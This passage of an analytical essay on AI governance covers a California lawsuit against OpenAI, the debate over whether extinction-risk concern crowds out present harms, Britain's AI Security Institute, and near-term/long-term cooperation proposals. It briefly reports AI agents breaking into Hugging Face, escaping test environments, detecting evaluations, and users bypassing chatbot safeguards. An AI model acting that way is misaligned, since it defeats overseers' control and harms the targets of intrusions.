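The case may be useful even if California doesn't win, because a lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to obtain documents. According to CyberScoop, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But nuisance cases can be extremely slow. One that California counties and cities brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge who rules against OpenAI would also have to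 decide what a safe test environment looks like without the help of a regulator's technical staff.

### Does research build expertise for later decisions?

Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in the expertise and contacts it builds for later decisions, rather than in the written results. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he contrasted this with a "product model", in which the value lies mainly in the answer, as with research on a COVID-19 vaccine.

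If Dafoe is right, someone who studies driverless car liability could use that expertise years later to advise a government on AI agents. Dafoe wanted AI governance to have close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking because nobody could predict which expertise would be needed. He still advised most people to focus on producing good research, since that is how they acquire the expertise.

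Several careers fit Dafoe's theory. Markus Anderljung of GovAI co-wrote the paper on frontier safety cases, reviewed a draft of the California report, and was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. Marie Buhl, the safety-case paper's lead author, went on to work on safety cases at Britain's AI Security Institute. Brundage also reviewed the California draft. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote both of its papers on measuring AGI.

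People have also moved from near-term problems to the governance of advanced AI. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, published an article on liability and insurance for driverless cars in 2017 and reviewed the California report on frontier AI in 2025. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who contributed to the report, is known for auditing commercial face recognition software for racial and gender bias.

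These examples show that researchers get to advise on important decisions, but not that their advice improves those decisions. They also leave out people who built up expertise that nobody asked for. Nobody seems to have tested whether such advisers help by comparing similar decisions made with and without them, so Dafoe's 80% estimate is still a guess.

One reader of Dafoe's essay doubted that expertise transfers between such different problems, since studying nuclear weapons teaches little about inequality. Expertise probably transfers most easily when the legal or technical tool stays the same. Geistfeld's knowledge of liability applies fairly directly to a lawsuit over AI agents, but much less to a treaty on training compute.

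### Jobs, elections and state laws

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 58% were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much. Later that year, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. But people could expect job losses and want regulation for unrelated reasons.

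Survey experiments give some reason to doubt that job fears will produce support for regulation. In three experiments described in a 2019 paper, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang didn't ask about rules for advanced AI, and the experiments came before ChatGPT, so the result might be different now.

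The 2026 elections showed that AI regulation was popular, but did not show that concern about jobs was the reason. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

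The group spent $8.2 million, nearly 30% of its total, opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Other groups spent millions supporting candidates who favour AI safety rules. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

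Hashim and Irwin think voters turned against Leading the Future's positions mainly because of incidents in which AI acted against its developers' wishes, rather than because of job losses. They were writing before the vote, and they aren't neutral, since their newsletter's coverage reportedly contributed to the backlash at OpenAI. Elections are also poor evidence about single issues, because people vote for a candidate for many reasons.

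The clearest political link between near-term and long-range AI policy is the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The provision would have blocked laws on hiring software, children's chatbots and frontier models, so trade unions, child safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general and people worried about AI catastrophe had reason to oppose it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

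In December 2025, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many state laws but not those on child safety. That exemption could divide the coalition, because a child safety group that gets it has less reason to defend rules for frontier models. By October 2026, Hashim and Irwin thought that supporting preemption without an equivalent federal standard had become politically untenable.

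Opponents of preemption agree that states should be allowed to regulate AI, but agreeing on the regulations is much harder. For example, a union that wants to slow down driverless trucks and a researcher who wants limits on training compute may have little in common besides their opposition to preemption.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Car crashes are frequent, local and easy to count. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, affect the whole world and have no precedent. The method used to calculate how many miles a driverless fleet needs shows how much this matters. Suppose a company tried to prove from its record alone that it met the target in Buhl and colleagues' example, a yearly risk below one in ten million:

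n = −ln(0.05) / 10^−7 ≈ 30 million years without such an event

Running 100 systems at once would reduce this to 300,000 years, but only if their failures were independent, and models from the same company can easily share a flaw. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is this safe by waiting to see whether it fails.

Unlike cars, some AI models can detect when they are being tested. An AI agent can also attack computers in any country, whereas San Francisco's problems with robotaxis mostly affect that city.

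Some tools cope with these differences much better than others.

| Tool | What happens when the harm is rare and global |
|---|---|
| Crash statistics | They fail as proof of safety, because there is no record to count |
| Incident reporting | It still works if companies must report near misses and someone investigates them |
| Safety cases | The structure still works, but the evidence is much weaker |
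| Levels of autonomy | They still show who is responsible, if controls enforce them |
| Recalls | They work only while the company controls every copy of the model |
| Liability | It deters moderate harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe |

Early rules can also make later ones worse. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet to warn that technical choices can persist long after their risks become clear. Email's original design, for example, didn't check who had sent a message, and engineers have been adding protections ever since.

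A law that used a single AGI level could have a similar problem. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at most other tasks would get a low overall level, and a rule that applied only from level 3 up would not cover it. Morris and colleagues recognised the danger of uneven abilities and gave the example of a system that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns ethical reasoning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues' scale for treating systems as either narrow or general and proposed five levels of generality instead.

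Safety cases could also become too rigid. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. Otherwise, a company could keep arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous after that is no longer true.

Compute thresholds are easier to correct if the law includes a way to change them. The European Commission, for example, can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that the law also allow for replacing the measure itself, since changing the number doesn't help if training compute stops being a good indicator of danger.

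Preemption carries the biggest risk of making a poor rule permanent. If a weak federal law overrides state laws, no state can try something better, and companies that have built their compliance around the weak law will lobby to keep it. Waiting for perfect evidence is also dangerous, because that evidence might come from a catastrophe. It makes sense to start early with duties that would be useful under almost any later system, such as reporting near misses and keeping records for investigators, and to put expiry dates on definitions and thresholds.

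## Whether concern about advanced AI crowds out present problems

A duty to report near misses can serve both near-term and long-range policy, but the two still compete for a legislature's limited time. Critics of long-range work say it takes time and money away from people AI is already harming.

### The distraction argument and its converse

The argument has four premises:

1. Attention and money for AI problems are limited.
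2. Talk of human extinction and other extreme risks attracts a large share of both.
3. Present harms, such as biased software and lost privacy, therefore get less.
4. AI companies gain from this shift, so they encourage it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collected versions of the argument that concern about advanced AI draws attention away from present problems, as made in the press. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages investment in AI companies, weakens calls for regulation and lets a few executives dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, called talk of extinction a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said the subject takes the focus away from "things that are really important right now".

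El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes an especially strong version of the argument. He says that money goes to rules nobody can design before superintelligence exists, that the largest firms escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only credible safety experts, and that the public accepts present harms to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but doesn't measure them. He also relies on the claim that nobody had seen AI systems behave in the ways that worry long-range researchers. That claim has been harder to make since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

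*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, makes the opposite complaint, that critics want to push extreme risks aside or into the distant future. Present problems have victims and deadlines, so a government that always deals with them first may never prepare for anything worse.

Both complaints depend on how likely the extreme risks are, because paying attention to a real danger isn't a distraction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied this disagreement by using language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers found 209 conclusions about extinction and similar risks, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises.

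On extinction and jobs, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered much more in arguments about AI companions, such as the one over whether an artificial friend provides real human connection.

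This suggests that evidence could settle much of the dispute, at least for onlookers. The experts may be harder to persuade. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months, but their views converged only a little. A single podcast host chose all the guests, so they may not represent the people who make the distraction argument.

### The survey experiments

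The best test of whether extreme risks distract the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). For the paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

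They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about extreme risks of AI, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

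The table shows the effect of reading about extreme risks. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column uses their corrected figures.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause extreme harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | No |
| AI's ability to cause extreme harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | No |
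| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | No |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | Yes |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | Yes |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | Yes |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | Yes |

The headlines made people more worried about extreme risks but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate ones. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than extreme ones.

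The main evidence for the distraction argument is the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which the larger third study didn't reproduce. The third study's published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop that large is unlikely. The paper's title still slightly overstates the finding, since the results section reports only no consistent evidence of distraction.

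The experiments also can't show the effect of years of coverage. Each participant read five headlines once, and by 2024 even the group that read none had probably seen plenty of news about AI and extinction.

People can worry about two risks at once, but institutions have to divide limited time and money between them. A participant who gives extinction a 9 can still give job loss a 9, whereas a committee that spends a day on extinction has one day less for job loss, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two charities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less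 visible.

### News, laws and grants

One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make AGI easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. But extreme risks ranked low in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sorted the risks in news coverage from 27 countries into six categories. Risks to society came first, followed by risks to legal rights, and extreme risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The sample left out Latin America, and a ranking doesn't show whether stories about extinction replaced other stories.

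Talk of extinction also seems to have been fairly ineffective at mobilising people, at least until recently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Campaigners who follow this advice could cause the opposite problem, winning support for rules on chatbots but none for rules on superintelligence.

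Public opinion had changed by September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If concern about extreme risks crowds out attention to present ones, the effect should be easier to see now. Yet in October eight states sued OpenAI mainly over harm to ordinary users, and Senator Wyden introduced his bill on unemployment benefits. Lawyers and legislators had probably started work on both before September, so it's too early to conclude much from them.

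US states enacted far more AI laws in 2025 than in 2020, mostly on near-term problems, even though talk of extreme risks had grown over that period. Swoboda and colleagues add that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job loss. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive.

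Swoboda and colleagues treat Newsom's choices as evidence that concern about advanced AI doesn't distract from present problems, but the bill he vetoed still took up legislators' time. It was one of the most fiercely contested AI bills of the year, and nobody knows what its supporters and opponents would have worked on otherwise. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, though the argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

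The European Union gives critics a better example, because it postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. However, the reason it gave was late preparation, not a change of priorities, and the same amendment addressed a present harm by banning AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

Grants to some of the best-known critics of present harms grew after extinction became a major topic in spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. AI safety funders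 expect to give far more, nearly $1.9 billion in 2026, but the difference could come from new donors rather than from money taken from bias research. Much of the AI safety money came from people who also fund global health, so if other causes lost funding, they may be unrelated to AI.

### Do AI companies gain?

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, as talk of human extinction from AI spread quickly. Swoboda and colleagues think it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both than that one caused the other. They also note that companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products.

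Companies don't all take the same side. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted current problems to get full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. This view suited Meta's interests, because the company was publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

By 2026, many opponents of regulation were attacking talk of extreme risks. Forlini writes that Trump administration officials denounced effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose members have long worried about AI. She presents this as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws. If warnings about extinction protected companies from regulation, these officials would have little reason to attack such warnings.

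A weaker version of the fourth premise is more plausible. A large company might welcome strict safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. California and New York limit this problem by exempting smaller developers from the strictest requirements. Companies can also use safety promises to look responsible while resisting rules on privacy or copyright. That might help them even if present harms get as much attention overall.

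### Britain's AI Safety Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit that focused on advanced AI. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered AI's effects on society, and a witness told a House of Commons committee that this part of the agenda included bias and discrimination.

The institute's original remit was broad. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for testing: abilities useful to criminals and weapon makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination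 and privacy.

The institute did some of this work. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described a test in which a language model gave career advice to imaginary teenagers. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When told that the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a historian. The institute also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images and found that newer models still produced stereotyped images.

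Bias soon became less prominent. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced the institute's first technical blog post on its model tests, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The institute then had only a little over 30 technical staff. In November *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported tests of 16 models and mentioned "impacts on society" but not bias.

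On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected what the institute had always focused on, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that publishes parliamentary records. This was a fair description of its main focus, but the government had explicitly promised work on bias and the institute had published some.

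In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks whether systems are trustworthy. The challenge offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the AI Security Institute now gets £66 million a year. This isn't a full comparison, because other public bodies also work on discrimination, but the challenge was clearly no substitute for a well-funded testing programme.

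The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the change for the loss of work on bias and free speech, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute was more worried about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence, because AI models have security weaknesses that could themselves endanger the country.

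By late 2026, the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but its published list of research areas did not mention bias. A staff shortage might explain the omission in 2024, but that explanation is much less convincing now. The institute still funds research on other present harms, including emotional dependence on AI companions and relying too heavily on AI to run services such as energy grids.

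So the institute did drop work on one present harm. The 2024 tests are consistent with extreme risks having taken priority over bias. But the 2025 decision mainly favoured national security and crime, and much of that crime is already happening. Without concern about advanced AI, the institute probably wouldn't have existed to run its tests of career advice.

### How work on extreme risks has helped with present ones

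The same tests can often serve both purposes. Before the 2023 summit, the institute worked with the company Faculty AI to test whether users could get around the safeguards on language models. Users did so immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. People need to know this to stop either terrorists or ordinary fraudsters from using chatbots.

The AI Security Institute now also studies impersonation scams and cybercrime, as its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains. In July 2026 it described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for security mistakes in their own research platform. It also publishes its testing software, Inspect, which other governments and some AI developers use.

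Disclosure can help in the same way. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, the eight states cited this evidence about autonomous agents in their lawsuits about ordinary consumers.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false. Given the experiments, that assumption is reasonable for public concern. It is too strong for budgets and staff, because the institute's researchers could have spent some of their time on career advice instead of cyberattacks.

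### What would show crowding out?

Judging whether concern about extreme risks crowds out present problems requires an estimate of how much attention those problems would otherwise have received, as well as a count of how often each subject comes up. Suppose a committee holds 20 AI hearings one year, two of them on extreme risks, and 40 the next year, 12 of them on extreme risks. The share on present problems falls from 90% to 70%, but the number rises from 18 to 28. Interest in extreme risks could still have crowded out some hearings. If the committee would otherwise have held 35 on present problems, that interest displaced seven.

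A good study would therefore need a comparison group. Researchers could compare committees whose chairs took up extreme risks with similar committees whose chairs didn't, before and after the change. They could also check whether foundations that started funding work on extreme risks then cut their grants for work on present harms more than similar foundations did. Interviews could help establish what staff would have worked on otherwise. The same methods could test whether attention to present problems delays work on advanced AI, for example by checking whether legislatures that were busy with chatbot laws took longer to pass rules for frontier models.

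Nobody seems to have done this. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, and the study of news coverage measured how often each risk appeared. The counts of House witnesses don't separate extreme risks from other subjects. Much of the necessary data is already public, though, including hearing transcripts and many foundations' grant records.

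## Proposals for working on both

Some work helps with both present and future AI problems, even if the two compete for time and money. Several researchers have tried to identify that work and find a basis for both camps to support it. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the camps would have to agree on first.

### A shared goal or shared research

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced the dispute between presentists and futurists to different starting points. Many futurists start from the moral view that future lives count as much as present ones, so they think the most important issues are those that could affect the most future people. Presentists start from existing AI, and the researchers among them often avoid speculation because it could damage their reputations. Baum noted that both sides can appeal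 to the same principle of equality. That principle is a reason to object to software that leads to longer prison sentences for Black defendants, but some futurists also use it to give such software lower priority than an AI that could affect far more lives.

Baum didn't try to settle this dispute. He wanted to replace it with one between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Presentists and futurists could both be societalists, and he suggested three things they could do together:

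- Norms: make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. Researchers who learn this while working on driverless cars may keep the habit when they build more advanced systems.
- Technical research: work on problems that affect weak and powerful systems alike. Baum's example is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm from AI.
- Policy: train lawyers and officials who understand AI, and set up institutions that will still be useful when the technology changes.

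These activities still make sense, but the new dividing line is less useful in 2026 because few people who build advanced AI say they do it for its own sake. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, so both the company and the states suing it would count as societalist.

The proposal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) requires less agreement, because each side only has to accept that the other's work is useful. Long-range researchers have a reason to follow present-day policy because decisions made now could change long-term outcomes. People who work on present problems could use long-range researchers' forecasts and contingency plans. This second benefit is probably smaller, since a labour ministry can use a forecast of what AI will do in five years but not a scenario about superintelligence.

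### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the camps agree on particular policies without settling their deeper disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. For example, two judges who disagree about why free speech matters can still agree that a newspaper may print a certain article. Stix and Maas also cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments supported despite very different ideas about where rights come from.

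In AI policy, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Identify a dispute that nobody is likely to resolve soon, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction.
2. Check that a practical problem is too urgent to wait for the answer.
3. Find a specific policy that each side would support for its own reasons.
4. Promote the policy together and leave the underlying dispute out of it.
5. Return to the dispute when there is more time, and check whether both sides still want the policy.

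One of their examples is a set of rules against AI that manipulates people. A presentist may want to protect today's users from apps that steer their choices, while a futurist may fear that a government could use the same technology to make its values permanent. They could support the same law without discussing which danger is worse.

Stix and Maas assumed that policymakers pay more attention to a united group than to several competing ones. They wanted people to cooperate soon, before public perceptions became fixed and other groups took over the debate.

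### Nanotechnology, DNA and missile defence

Stix and Maas support their argument with three historical cases, but none of them tests it very well.

In the early 2000s, nanotechnology had a similar split. Mainstream researchers were developing better materials, while followers of the engineer Eric Drexler expected molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products atom by atom. Drexler and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley debated the idea in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) concluded that publications like this debate helped turn a complex set of uncertainties into two polarized views.

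The dispute also affected a US law. A version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that sympathised with Drexler, an industry group approached Senator John McCain's staff to ask them to remove the study. The final act instead called for a study of molecular self-assembly, which scientists had already achieved.

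It is less clear that the split hurt nanotechnology as a whole. Drexler's side lost, but the same act increased federal funding for mainstream work and provided for studies of the technology's ethical and social effects. That funding was due to pass $1 billion a year in 2008.

The cancelled study could have been a good incompletely theorized agreement. Drexler's supporters expected it to prove him right, and his critics should have expected the opposite. It failed because the industry group didn't want the public to associate its members with Drexler's ideas. Stix and Maas's method doesn't work when one side gains by excluding the other.

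Their second case is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety standards for combining DNA from different organisms. This case fits the method better, because the organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left out larger questions such as biological weapons. But many of the participants ran such experiments themselves and could follow the standards they had agreed on, whereas AI policy researchers have to persuade companies and governments.

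The third case is the group of scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They agreed on concrete goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. However, they shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so they agreed on the reasons as well as the policy. They succeeded even though some prominent physicists, such as Edward Teller, supported missile defence, which suggests that a field can have influence without being united.

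### When such an agreement should end

Stix and Maas call their method a stopgap. It suits situations where action is urgent and the theoretical dispute is far from settled, so it should end when either condition no longer holds.

An agreement can also collapse if AI changes and the policy stops serving one side's purposes. This may surprise the other side, because the two never discussed those purposes. Agreeing early may also prevent both sides from finding a better policy that more argument might have led them to. According to Stix and Maas, the worst outcome is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without changing what anyone does.

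Stix and Maas don't give a test for deciding when the time has come. Legislators could provide one by giving the law an expiry date, so that both sides would have to say whether they still wanted it.

### A list, a joint statement and a third position

*Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) puts short-term and long-term problems on one list of ten priorities: scientific understanding of AI, safety and fairness, regulation, disinformation, academics' access to computing and models, keeping talented people in universities, jobs, diplomacy, slow psychological and cultural effects, and catastrophic outcomes. Horvitz, Conitzer and the two colleagues who wrote it with them have each founded or led Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI.

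Anyone who agrees that all ten subjects matter can support this list. Horvitz and colleagues don't rank them or say how much to spend on each, and they describe the recommendations as "high-level and broad". Much of the list is therefore close to the vagueness that worried Stix and Maas. The item on catastrophes is more specific, since it calls for laws to stop the deployment of powerful systems that don't meet standards of due diligence.

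A better test of cooperation comes from people who strongly disagree. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 Asterisk essay by two groups with rival views of the future. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. The two groups nevertheless agreed on independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and keeping current AI from controlling critical systems.

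One of their shared forecasts has already failed. They expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it was solving famous open problems in mathematics. None of the policies depended on that forecast, so both groups can still support them, which is an advantage of agreeing on policies instead of predictions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since set out a position between the camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and have started a research organisation, STABL, to develop it. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so the three researchers want to know how to make trials faster.

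They also want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures and attacks, to become central to managing AI risks. This is a promising area for joint work because a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is a software bug, a criminal or an AI system out of control. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for US critical infrastructure, where they say adoption of AI is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks.

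But people who accept the whole position have to agree on how AI will change society, which is much more than Stix and Maas require. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that others expect to slow it down. Someone who believes this will want to slow AI development. Kapoor and colleagues accept that delay can provide valuable time, but they reject it as the main safeguard.

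Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions for their own sake. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars. A union that wants to protect drivers' jobs might therefore find people who fear extinction from AI easier to work with than Kapoor and colleagues, since the union and those people could both support slower AI development.

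Bender and Muldowney (2026) argue in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* that it is untenable to recognise AI's harms and still leave room for responsible use. They could still join an incompletely theorized agreement on a particular restriction, because joining wouldn't require them to approve of AI.

### Who would support mandatory incident reporting?

People with each of these views would have a reason to support a law that makes companies report both serious harm from their AI systems and near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment without damaging anything. State laws mostly leave out near misses.

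| View | Reason to support the law |
|---|---|
| Presentists | Victims and regulators get a record of harm that is already happening |
| Futurists | Near misses may be the only warning before a catastrophe |
| Baum | The law creates an institution that will still be useful as AI changes |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Reports about today's AI improve forecasts, and forecasts help officials decide what to ask for |
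| Stix and Maas | The policy is specific, and each side can support it for its own reasons |
| Horvitz and colleagues | Regulation should encourage companies to report new capabilities |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions need evidence about AI's real effects in order to adapt |

Some of these reasons are inferences from broader arguments. The clearest direct support comes from the joint essay, in which Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team all want information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly.

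Presentists and futurists start to disagree when they have to define an incident. A biased hiring tool may never produce a single incident to report, so a presentist would want regular statistics from every employer that uses such tools. A futurist would care more about reports from a handful of frontier developers, including reports on models they use only internally. Publishing the reports is also contentious, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a company's servers would help the victim's lawyers but could also help the next attacker.

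The budget is even harder to agree on. Suppose the agency has 50 investigators who each work 45 weeks a year, for a total of 2,250 weeks. A chatbot complaint takes three weeks to investigate and an escaped agent takes 75. The agency could investigate:

- 2,250 / 3 = 750 complaints and no escapes, or
- 15 escapes, which take 1,125 weeks, and 1,125 / 3 = 375 complaints.

Investigating one escape takes as much time as investigating 25 complaints. To choose between these plans, officials have to decide how much worse it is to miss the lessons of an escape than to ignore a complaint. The agreement let everyone avoid that kind of question. Baum expected societalists to keep disagreeing about priorities and to bargain as politicians do. They could, for example, give each type of investigation its own budget. Both sides might dislike the split but still prefer it to having no law.

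### Publishing frontier models

Bargaining is much less useful when a decision can't be divided or reversed. An example is a ban on open-weight frontier models.

Many people who focus on present problems have good reasons to oppose a ban on publishing model weights. Published weights let independent researchers test a model for bias without the developer's permission, and they make smaller companies and poorer countries less dependent on a few large firms. But users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall all the copies, which gives people who fear a catastrophe good reasons to want a ban.

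Horvitz and colleagues address both concerns with a list that includes better access to models for academics and laws to keep unsafe powerful systems from being deployed. These proposals are hard to support together when a company wants to publish a powerful model whose safety is in doubt. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections beyond preventing their spread. This approach won't satisfy someone who thinks no defence would be good enough.

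The camps are not entirely opposed on this issue. Stix and Maas thought both could support more caution about publishing research that people might misuse, and a campaigner against AI-generated sexual images may also want limits on open models. One partial solution is for developers to give approved researchers access to the weights, which would help with testing for bias but leave the same companies in control. Another is for a government to delay publication for a year so that defenders can prepare, but it would still have to choose between permanent release and continued restriction afterwards.
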